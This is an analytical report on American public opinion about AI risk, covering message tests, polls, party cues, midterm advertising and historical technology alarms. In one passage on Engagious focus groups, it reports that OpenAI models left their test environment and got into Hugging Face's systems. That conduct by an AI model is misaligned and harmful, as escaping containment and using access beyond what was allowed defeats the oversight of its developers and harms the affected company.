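The researchers say they infer these mechanisms from other fields and have no direct experiments on AI. Their results fit some of the mechanisms better than others.

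The idea that people avoid thinking about death is the weakest of the three explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, yet they outscored messages about inequality and mental health. The researchers say *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, mobilised the public because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so the danger felt personal. But if reminders of death make people turn away, those memories should have made the film less effective.

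People who misjudge exponential growth could find a detailed forecast of runaway progress unrealistic. This matters less for a one-sentence message, which readers can accept or reject without calculating anything.

The idea that people need a personal connection to a harm best fits their strong response to jobs and children. But in the Seismic survey, some of the people most likely to act were concerned about harms they did not expect to suffer themselves. The researchers sorted respondents into 20 groups by attitude and picked out the groups that were both worried about AI and likely to take part in civic action. One of these groups, which they call World Guardians, votes often and signs petitions. Its members feel that their own jobs are fairly safe and worry more about future generations and about AI in warfare and politics.

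A message may need to describe a particular person, even if the reader has nothing in common with them. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about AI harm caused more concern when they had an identifiable victim, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story was about a catastrophic risk, with a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. If this is right, extinction messages fail partly because they describe billions of victims and no one in particular, a problem that a novelist or film-maker could solve.

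### Choosing a message and being changed by it

The message people find most compelling may not be the one that changes their minds. A mother who already worries about her son's use of chatbots, but has never thought about extinction, might pick a message about children as the most compelling because she agrees with it, and be no more worried than before. She might pick a message about extinction as the least compelling, yet sign a petition about it a week later because it introduced a danger she hadn't considered. MaxDiff would rank the message about children higher, although the one about extinction would be more useful to a campaigner who wanted to change her behaviour.

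MaxDiff is therefore probably a good measure of what people already care about. To measure change, researchers would show each person a single message, or none, and count how many signed a real petition.

Two studies suggest that messages about extinction can change people's views. Americans who read Roniger's articles about catastrophic risk were more supportive of a federal AI agency than a control group. Noah Wilson, an advocate of more public communication on AI risk, ran a small pilot study with a three-minute article on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Fifty-two percent of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson's study is weak evidence because it was a small pilot run by an advocate. Neither study compared messages about extinction with messages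 about jobs or children, and a message about children might have been more persuasive.

The purpose of the Seismic research also matters, because Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public. They hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in the June survey, and they present the message test as confirmation.

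Advocates' polls deserve some suspicion. In *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* (2026), Jain complains that interest groups dominate polling on issues, often word questions in a biased way and sometimes leave out unwelcome findings. The Seismic researchers do not seem to have hidden an awkward result, since they take extinction risk seriously and still published a test of messages in which it came last. There is more reason to be suspicious of the campaign they recommended on the basis of that ranking.

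### Why people who fear extinction rank it low

By September 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they took the dangers of AI seriously. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of 1,202 adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll that month, in which about two thirds saw a moderate risk.

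These results are compatible with extinction coming last in the Seismic test. A respondent might be very concerned about jobs and children and somewhat concerned about extinction. Quinnipiac would count that person among the 73%, but in a MaxDiff exercise they would always choose jobs or children over extinction.

People can be concerned about something without expecting it to happen. A homeowner can worry about fire but consider it unlikely and think about the mortgage more often. When Jain's survey asked voters how likely extinction was, only 27% said it was likely.

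Even voters who thought AI would probably end humanity rarely gave it priority. According to Jain, 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two (4% of all voters). These figures come from rounded percentages and could easily be off by half, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make people hardly more likely to name it as a top issue.

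Jain concludes in the headline that these voters don't care, but some of them may not have meant "likely" very seriously, since agreeing with an alarming statement in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. Others may expect the danger decades from now, or doubt that Congress could do anything about it. Roniger's results suggest that people with such doubts support regulation less, and the doubts may also lead them to give it lower priority.

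Americans also seem much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself, as Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the September poll. In Navigator's October survey, 44% chose safety and security as one of their top two concerns, ahead of the economy and society, each chosen by 35%. But the safety option combined scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so it may have come first because of scams.

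The Seismic test is also a year old, and extinction might do better in a repeat because people have since had real events to think about.

### A real incident in place of executives' warnings

In July and August 2026, Engagious, an American focus group company, tested messages on AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a handheld dial up or down as they listened to a script, so that researchers could see which sentences the audience responded to well or badly. The results are in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

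The script began with present harms such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, then moved on to catastrophic risks and finally to proposed rules. In the July round, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, the full extent of an incident became public in which OpenAI models had left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* discussed the incident at the time. Engagious replaced the executives in the script with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, future risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now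 seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

The participants then began to mention films and series, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. This reverses the order in the common claim about Hollywood. People had remembered the films for years, but that had not made them believe the executives. After hearing about a real case, they used the films to make sense of it. However, the second script included an admission that AI risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which partly invited these comparisons.

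That admission also makes the test harder to interpret. Engagious changed at least three things between the rounds. It added the incident, acknowledged the science fiction and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the two scripts, and the memo gives neither dial scores nor the number of participants. The incident is the most likely cause of the change, because participants reacted to it so strongly, but the admission may have helped by acknowledging an objection that sceptical listeners already had.

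Engagious does not say who paid for the tests, but its memo recommends a story in support of "safety guardrails", which suggests that the client wanted to persuade people. Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation and found its arguments weak. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, though an AI company's advertising agency might have written a more persuasive script.

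Participants in a July study backed all six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. So people don't need to believe in extinction risk to support rules that would reduce it. Conservatives accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrust bureaucracy.

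The incident fits the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. It fits the self-reference effect less well, since a break-in at a technology company has little to do with most people's lives. Most participants had not heard of the incident, which also shows that a major AI story may reach few people who do not follow technology news.

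AI's priority rose fourteen points over the year in Navigator's surveys, and ten of those points came between August and October, after the incident. The incident may have contributed, but warnings from industry figures were also in the news in September and an election campaign was under way. A series of polls can't separate the three effects.

### Searches after reports of suicides linked to chatbots

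Trippenbach and colleagues also examined worldwide Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were always rare. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement by scientists and company heads on the risk of extinction. The first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England that November, had little effect on searches.

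Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher, with peaks in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, after news reports linked chatbots to the deaths of a man in Belgium, a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. The last peak was the most important for policy because searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero on the same chart, rose with it.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a story about one child's death can interest people in regulation when years of warnings about extinction have not. They think parents respond because it is easy to imagine losing a child this way. Their June survey had already found that 69% of parents worried about their children developing a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried about a friendship. The researchers acknowledge that vivid cases can make people think such deaths are more common than they are.

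The chart exaggerates the contrast. Google Trends does not publish search counts. It scales each chart so that the highest point is 100, which can make a term that many people search for look like zero beside a very tall peak. People also use different search terms. Someone worried about extinction may search for "will AI kill us", and someone who wants new rules may search for the name of a bill.

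People search for many reasons, including curiosity, fear for a relative and homework. State attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots around that time, so some people who searched for "AI regulation" may have been following that story. The researchers call the data illustrative and say that search patterns don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation. Their chart is better evidence of which stories catch people's attention than of what people want governments to do.

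### Deepfakes and other harms missing from the test

Deepfakes are common in lists of AI incidents, but the Seismic test did not include them as a theme. Other surveys show widespread worry about fake content. In a multi-country survey, 64% of people worried that AI content and bots were manipulating elections, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) found that 44% of Americans expected AI to increase false information, while a third expected it to reduce it. Navigator's October 2026 list combined fake content, dependence on AI and students failing to learn into one option, which 35% put in their top two.

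None of these questions is about deepfakes alone. The polls mostly cover damage to elections, such as from a forged speech by a candidate. A fake nude picture harms an identifiable person who can talk to a reporter. Such pictures might do more to build support for regulation if vividness matters as much as the experiment on identifiable victims suggests, but nobody seems to have compared them with job loss, harm to children and extinction in a single experiment.

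Surveys that list different harms find different top concerns. Seismic's six themes did not include privacy. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps, compared with 56% and 21% for job creation. Lists also go out of date. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, asked 403 people about 16 concerns in October 2025 and then named several that had become prominent too late to include, such as the effect of data centres on local communities.

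A year later, 72% of Americans in the Quinnipiac survey opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Gallup found that 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction as extremely important to their vote for Congress, according to EconoTimes. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". People can go to a planning meeting about a nearby data centre, and legislators can vote to stop it, but campaigners against deepfakes or misaligned systems first have to explain what anyone could do about them.

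## How party loyalty changes the effect of a frame

Many Americans learn about AI from politicians and partisan news outlets, so supporters of different parties can get different advice about the same story. Reporters often say that AI divides the parties, which may mean that one party's supporters want regulation less, or that the two parties' supporters want it for different reasons or trust different people to carry it out.

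### Support, reasons and trust

Navigator Research found in October 2026 that most Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more AI regulation. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers*, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) surveyed 2,980 Americans and found that most supporters of each party thought government does too little to regulate AI. A September online poll of 1,007 likely voters, *Trump and AI* (2026), covered safety, innovation and the president, and a YouGov poll that month, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), covered how serious the risks are.

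| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | Government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 72% | 68% |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Puts safety before innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
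| *Trump and AI*, September | Approves of Trump's handling of AI | 4% | 15% | 40% |

Republicans and Democrats differ by 7 points on safety, by 13 to 18 on regulation and by 36 on Trump. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. In a typical national poll of 1,165 people, described in AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), the margin of error was 5.4 points for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. The margin on the gap between two groups is larger than either group's own margin. For Democrats and Republicans it is √(5.4² + 6.0²), or about 8 points, and for independents and Republicans it is about 10. Navigator's finding that independents want regulation less than Republicans do could therefore easily be wrong. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found the opposite order.

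In the AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), majorities of both parties also said AI was developing too fast. So the parties do differ in how much they support regulation, but the gap is fairly small.

The parties differ more in their reasons for wanting regulation. Only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, yet about twice as many wanted more regulation, so some must want it without considering the risks very serious. Distrust of technology companies may be one reason. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of Americans, including most Republicans, did not trust big tech companies at all to act in society's interest when building data centres. Environmental concerns divide the parties more predictably. In the poll described in EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts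 of AI*, Democrats worried more than Republicans about the impact of every industry in the poll, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

Americans agree more about which institutions to trust than about which politicians to trust. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted none of those listed. In an October poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" probably helped, because it reassures people that the other party won't be in charge. Judging by the last row of the table, a question that named the president would have divided respondents much more.

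### The race with China

The most common frame against regulating AI is that regulation would let China overtake the United States, and it appeals more to Republicans. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were still split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

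Americans are much more willing to slow AI development when a question doesn't mention losing to a rival. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The two polls differ in more than the mention of a rival, so we can't tell how much of the difference in responses comes from the frame. But the difference fits the weighted-sum model, with falling behind as a consideration against slowing down.

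Rivalry with China can also be an argument for regulation. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a "national security framework" on AI and for slower development so that the government and its partners could catch up, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, wanted tighter controls on exports of AI chips. In the message tests in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), conservative and liberal participants backed six measures, including stronger export controls. A voter who fears China can therefore oppose a pause at home and support a ban on selling chips abroad, and a pollster who asked only about "regulation" would miss the difference.

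### Which party voters trust on AI

Two polls in September 2026 differed on which party had the advantage on AI. Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage" among 1,074 likely voters.

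Chance explains part of this. When a poll of n people gives two parties shares p₁ and p₂, the margin of error on the lead is

1.96 × √{[p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n}

With Republicans at 42% and Democrats at 40% among 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the Republican lead is about 5.6 points, nearly three times the lead itself. The margin for the difference between the leads in two such polls is about 8 points, so two equally good polls could put Republicans ahead by two and Democrats ahead by five without any change in public opinion.

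The make-up of the sample also matters. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those aged 18 to 29. If a pollster expected young voters to make up five points more of the electorate and the middle-aged group five points less, the overall Republican lead would fall by 0.05 × 47, or about 2.4 points, enough to erase it.

Wording could have had a larger effect than either. Someone who thinks Republicans would build AI faster and Democrats would restrain it could pick either party when asked who would "handle" AI, depending on whether they had building or restraining in mind. Rasmussen also asked whether the government needs to regulate AI or should stay out of the way and let the free market decide, and 64% chose regulation. If people answered that question first, they may have judged the parties by their willingness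 to regulate, which probably helps Democrats. Trump's attack on AI warnings also came just before the interviews, on 14 September. The safest conclusion is that neither party clearly owned the issue.

### When a party cue outweighs a frame

A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about which position its supporters should take. A voter with no time to study AI liability can follow a politician who usually shares her values. A party cue can also override the content of a policy. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare plan and told some of them which party supported it. Students largely backed the plan their own party was said to support, even when it conflicted with their usual views.

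The weighted sum can include this by treating the party's position as one more consideration:

A = (1 − w) × Σ wᵢvᵢ + w × c

Here c is how strongly the party favours or opposes the policy, and w is the weight a person gives to the party. Suppose a Republican scores AI regulation at +2 for preventing harm and −1 for slowing the country in its race with China. With equal weights her attitude is +0.5, and a story about harm that moves the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises it to +1.1. Suppose her party's leader then opposes regulation, with c = −3. If she gives him a weight of 0.1, her attitude is +0.15 without the story and +0.69 with it. If she gives him a weight of 0.5, it is −1.25 without the story and −0.95 with it. The stronger cue makes her an opponent with or without the story and halves the framing effect, from 0.6 with no cue to 0.3.

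Political scientists have studied what makes w large. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus reported in 2013 that when people learned the parties were far apart on an issue, they followed their own party's endorsement and paid little attention to how strong the arguments were. When the parties were closer together, stronger arguments persuaded people in both. A 2016 experiment by Kevin Mullinix added another factor, how much the outcome mattered to participants personally. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes his design, in which some participants saw the parties' usual positions reversed. The reversal helps identify party loyalty, because Republicans who oppose a tax might be following their party or their own views, but those who support it once told that their party does are probably following their party.

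For AI, these conditions were only partly met by late 2026. Rothschild describes Democrats as lacking a unified position and other Republicans as holding more nuanced positions than Trump. Voters can't follow a party's position if they don't know what it is, and they have less reason to follow it if the party's politicians disagree with each other.

### An experiment with a politician who has no party

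In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why AI had not polarised voters in rich democracies. They ran a preregistered survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Most participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing. The optimistic statement promised growth, new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing, so they read it more carefully than most people read a politician's speech.

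In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, or about 0.14 standard deviations, which is close to the effects of the negative articles in the American experiments. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But intervention could mean subsidies as well as restrictions. When participants chose from nine specific policies, all three statements slightly increased support for regulation, including the optimistic one.

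The researchers also asked people whether they would sign a real petition on Change.org, with a choice of optimistic, pessimistic and balanced texts. In the control group 45% were willing, but only around 3% of the whole sample signed. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by 3 and 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement, which was the most like an alarming news story, had no significant effect, and this partly undercuts the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*.

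In this study, the optimistic statement changed the minds only of people who had been pessimistic, and the warnings about jobs mostly affected people who had been optimistic. These results on polarisation are surprising because people dismiss arguments against their side on many political issues. Readers of the optimistic and balanced statements also shifted towards the balanced petition. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or by country.

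Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties avoid AI because the public leans towards the middle and nobody yet knows who will win and lose from it. A populist party gains little from an extreme position that few voters share. This was a reasonable account of 2024, but it applies less well to 2026, because the fictitious politician belonged to no party. The experiment shows that people are open to both sides when they have no party cue to follow, but not how they would have responded if the statements had come from Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, the 2024 presidential candidates.

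Unlike the experiments with news articles, this one surveyed some of its participants again about two months later. Among the 2,991 who answered, the researchers found no remaining differences between the groups. But with around 750 people in each group, the follow-up could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points, as large as the biggest original effect. If that effect had halved every three or four weeks, as some experiments with chatbots suggest, little more than one point would have remained, too little for the follow-up to detect.

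### How AI compares with climate change

Before 2026, AI did not look like a strongly partisan scientific issue in the way climate change did. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel of American adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on qualities such as credibility, prudence and freedom from bias. AI scientists had the worst ratings, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences. However, respondents' ideology and choice of media predicted their views of climate scientists much better than their views of AI scientists.

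The study measured views of scientists, which may not match views of regulation. Other evidence on AI itself is consistent with the study's findings, at least for 2025. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*).

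Politics can matter even where parties do not campaign on AI, as in Germany. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 government survey of 1,506 people with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers help to predict which others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's proposed rules were strict enough. The link with politics appeared early, in 2023, but its direction is an assumption, because the researchers set up the model so that political views could influence opinions of AI but not the reverse.

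In the United States, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals possibly became more worried because they saw more alarming coverage, or because Trump's enthusiasm for AI made them suspicious of it. A party cue can push the other party's supporters in the opposite direction, but these figures can't show whether that happened here.

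### Did Republicans follow Trump?

Trump's statements in autumn 2026 were the clearest test so far of a party cue on AI. On 14 September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". ABC News reported that he argued on social media that regulation would put American AI at a disadvantage to China. The same month he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. In early November, Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

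There is no sign that Republican support for AI regulation fell far after Trump's September posts. It should have fallen if Republicans took their opinions on AI from him. *Trump and AI* reports a survey from 15 and 16 September, straight after the first posts, in which 73% of Republican respondents put safety before innovation and 18% chose innovation. In October, 61% of Republicans told Navigator they wanted more regulation. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that Trump's administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

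None of these figures has a matching figure for Republicans from the same pollster just before the posts, so a moderate fall in their support could have gone unnoticed. Comparing different pollsters doesn't solve this, because their results can differ by about as much as any plausible effect of a president's posts. In March, ABC News reported, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans thought government was not doing enough to regulate AI, nine points more than the Annenberg Public Policy Center found at about the same time.

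The samples of Republicans are also small. With a margin of error of 6 points in each of two polls, a change in Republican opinion has to be larger than about 8.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. National totals are even less sensitive to changes among Republicans. Rasmussen's total in favour of regulation rose from 61% in March to 64% in the days after the posts, but if Republicans are a third of voters, a fall of six points among them would lower the total by only two.

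Trump's posts may also have had an effect that polls can't detect. AI company insiders were publicly warning about disaster in the same weeks, and Republican support for regulation might have risen without the posts. If a cue cancels out a frame, opinion stays the same, just as it would if neither had any effect.

Republicans' uncertainty about Trump's AI policy is the best evidence of why his cue was weak. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of his handling of the presidency, 23% disapproved and almost none were unsure. On AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. When asked about his priorities, 42% thought he put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first. Many Republicans therefore either hadn't heard his message or hadn't understood it as an instruction. They could also look to other Republicans, such as Rogers, who wanted to slow AI down.

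This could change. By November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes. That left fewer than one in five without an opinion, compared with 29% in the September poll of likely voters. As more people learn where he stands, his position may carry more weight, but he has also made it harder to follow by accepting guardrails and then rejecting "robust regulation". His approval ratings don't measure whether Republicans became more supportive of rules after he accepted guardrails, and the rejection came too soon afterwards for a poll to separate the two effects.

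In a controlled test, researchers would show Republicans a story about AI harm, a statement by Trump, both or neither. Some of those shown a statement could see one of his September posts, and others his November remark. Using these real statements would let researchers test opposite cues from the same politician without inventing a quotation.

### Frames in the midterm campaign

Interest groups on both sides of the regulation debate bought midterm advertising, and some of the best-known ads said little about AI. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill.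 Its ads attacked his past work at Palantir, a software company that supplied federal immigration enforcement. Bores said he had left over the company's immigration enforcement contract.

In a Democratic primary, a link to immigration raids signals whether a candidate belongs to the party, so it could hurt a supporter of AI regulation without changing any voter's opinion of that regulation. On the other side, Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, backed candidates of both parties who favoured safeguards. One of its early campaigns supported Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee who is known for her work on children's safety online. Both groups seem to have expected voters to care more about something other than AI policy.

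Candidates also chose familiar frames. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, talked about lawsuits against social media companies and limits on chatbots' contact with children. His opponent, Talarico, concentrated on chips and lost jobs. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed used Trump's statements against Rogers and argued that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted, although Rogers had called for slower AI development. Attacks like this encourage voters to judge a candidate by his party instead of his stated policy, and they would make AI more partisan if enough candidates copied them.

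An advertisement's content doesn't show whether it worked. Campaigns also usually advertise in close races, so comparing places with and without the advertisements would be misleading unless someone had picked the places at random.

### What partisan outlets tell their audiences

Partisan outlets pass on frames and also cues about what their side thinks. On 16 September 2026 the conservative site RedState covered the release of a documentary on Netflix, probably *The AI Doc*, which arrived there that month. Becker (2026), in *What Are the Odds?*, called it an "AI doomer doc" and linked its timing to a Senate bill for an AI "kill switch". The headline encourages readers to ask who arranged the film's release before they have considered whether its claims are true. It also signals that people on their side regard the film as propaganda. Readers who later watch it may be less absorbed by the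 story.

Other conservative coverage has been friendlier to regulation. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* that both parties' supporters backed a federal AI agency and government-designed tests for AI developers. This gives conservative readers a different cue, that people like them already want rules. One of the two articles appeared before Trump's posts and the other after, but two articles can't show that the posts changed conservative coverage.

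Allaham and colleagues found that extinction featured more in safety stories from right-leaning outlets, yet YouGov found that liberals became more worried about extinction than conservatives did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if audiences simply absorbed the harms their own outlets stressed. One explanation is that these stories, which came from a small sample, may not have reached many readers. Conservative outlets may also have mentioned extinction to mock the idea, which a count of topics would not show.

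## What past alarms about technology led to

Sceptics of AI regulation often respond to alarming films by pointing out that people once feared radio serials, comic books and arcade games, and that hardly anyone does now. Whether this history supports their argument depends on what the earlier alarms led to and which were mistaken.

### Panics and warnings

A technology panic is a wave of public alarm about a new technology that is out of proportion to the harm later found. Nobody can apply this definition while the alarm is going on, because the harm is still unknown. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses the term more loosely, for any period when the general population worries intensely about a technology, so it can include alarms that later proved justified.

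Some alarms prove justified. In 1925 public health researchers warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison people. American officials allowed it anyway, and it harmed children for half a century before the country began phasing it out.

Other warnings look wrong afterwards because people acted on them. Scientists warned in the 1970s and 1980s that chemicals in fridges and spray cans would destroy much of the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut them, and most of the ozone layer is still there. Atmospheric models give a good idea of what would have happened without the cuts. The millennium bug is harder to judge. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. But little also went wrong in countries that had spent far less, so some of the work was probably unnecessary.

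A warning can also be correct even if the disaster it warns of never happens. If someone accurately puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, then nine times out of ten it will not happen and the warning will look like a panic.

Orben wants to explain why much the same alarm keeps returning. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and she compared them to alcoholics. Americans had owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and owned 44 million by 1940. Researchers later asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben describes a cycle of four stages:

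1. A technology spreads quickly, usually among children, and people blame it for a social problem that already worries them.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them attention, and ask scientists to find the answer.
3. Scientists have no theory left over from the last technology, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new one harms everybody who uses it.
4. Before they reach better questions, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to that.

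During an alarm about a technology, people may give little weight to existing evidence. An American task force concluded that television violence was a major contributor to violence in society, although an important earlier study had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

### *The Day After* and nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Estimates of its audience range from 80 to 100 million people. In the film, farmers, a doctor and a student survive the explosions, but most of them later die of radiation sickness. The film leaves unclear who started the war. According to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), the film-makers turned down the Defense Department's help because officials wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union.

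Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties and printed discussion guides, and one boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives predicted hysteria. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, which worked with the freeze campaigners, cleared their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers, but the help hotlines stayed largely quiet.

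Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* on the night it aired. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that the programme did not transform views of nuclear war or nuclear weapons. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose policies the nuclear freeze campaigners opposed. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll that also found no change in support for a freeze, but this may well be the same study, since one of the 1986 study's researchers taught there.

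Part of the explanation may be that support had little room to rise. Overpeck notes that by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans already backed a nuclear freeze in some polls.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed the same people two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them. They rated their chances of surviving one lower, were less keen to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

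Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed to the publicity around it. This makes the film's own effect hard to calculate. If concern rose by 12 points among viewers and by 9 among everyone else, comparing the two groups would give an effect of 3 points, which is too low if the publicity also frightened non-viewers. Comparing viewers before and after the film would give 12 points, which is too high if other news also frightened them. The West German parliament approved the deployment of American missiles two days after the broadcast, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks the next day.

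Crossen and colleagues also measured what people did, using contacts with Congress, the White House and anti-nuclear groups, and found no change. This is compatible with the survey, because many more people say they will act than actually do, as Battiston and colleagues found with their petition on AI. Viewers who have lost faith in their own influence seem especially unlikely to follow through.

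Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David and wrote on 10 October that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed" (*Diary Entry*, 1983). He concluded that America must have a deterrent and see that there was never a nuclear war. On 18 November, according to another diary entry, he thought the film was anti-nuclear propaganda and planned to "take it over" by presenting it as an argument for his existing policy. His secretary of state made that argument on ABC straight after the broadcast.

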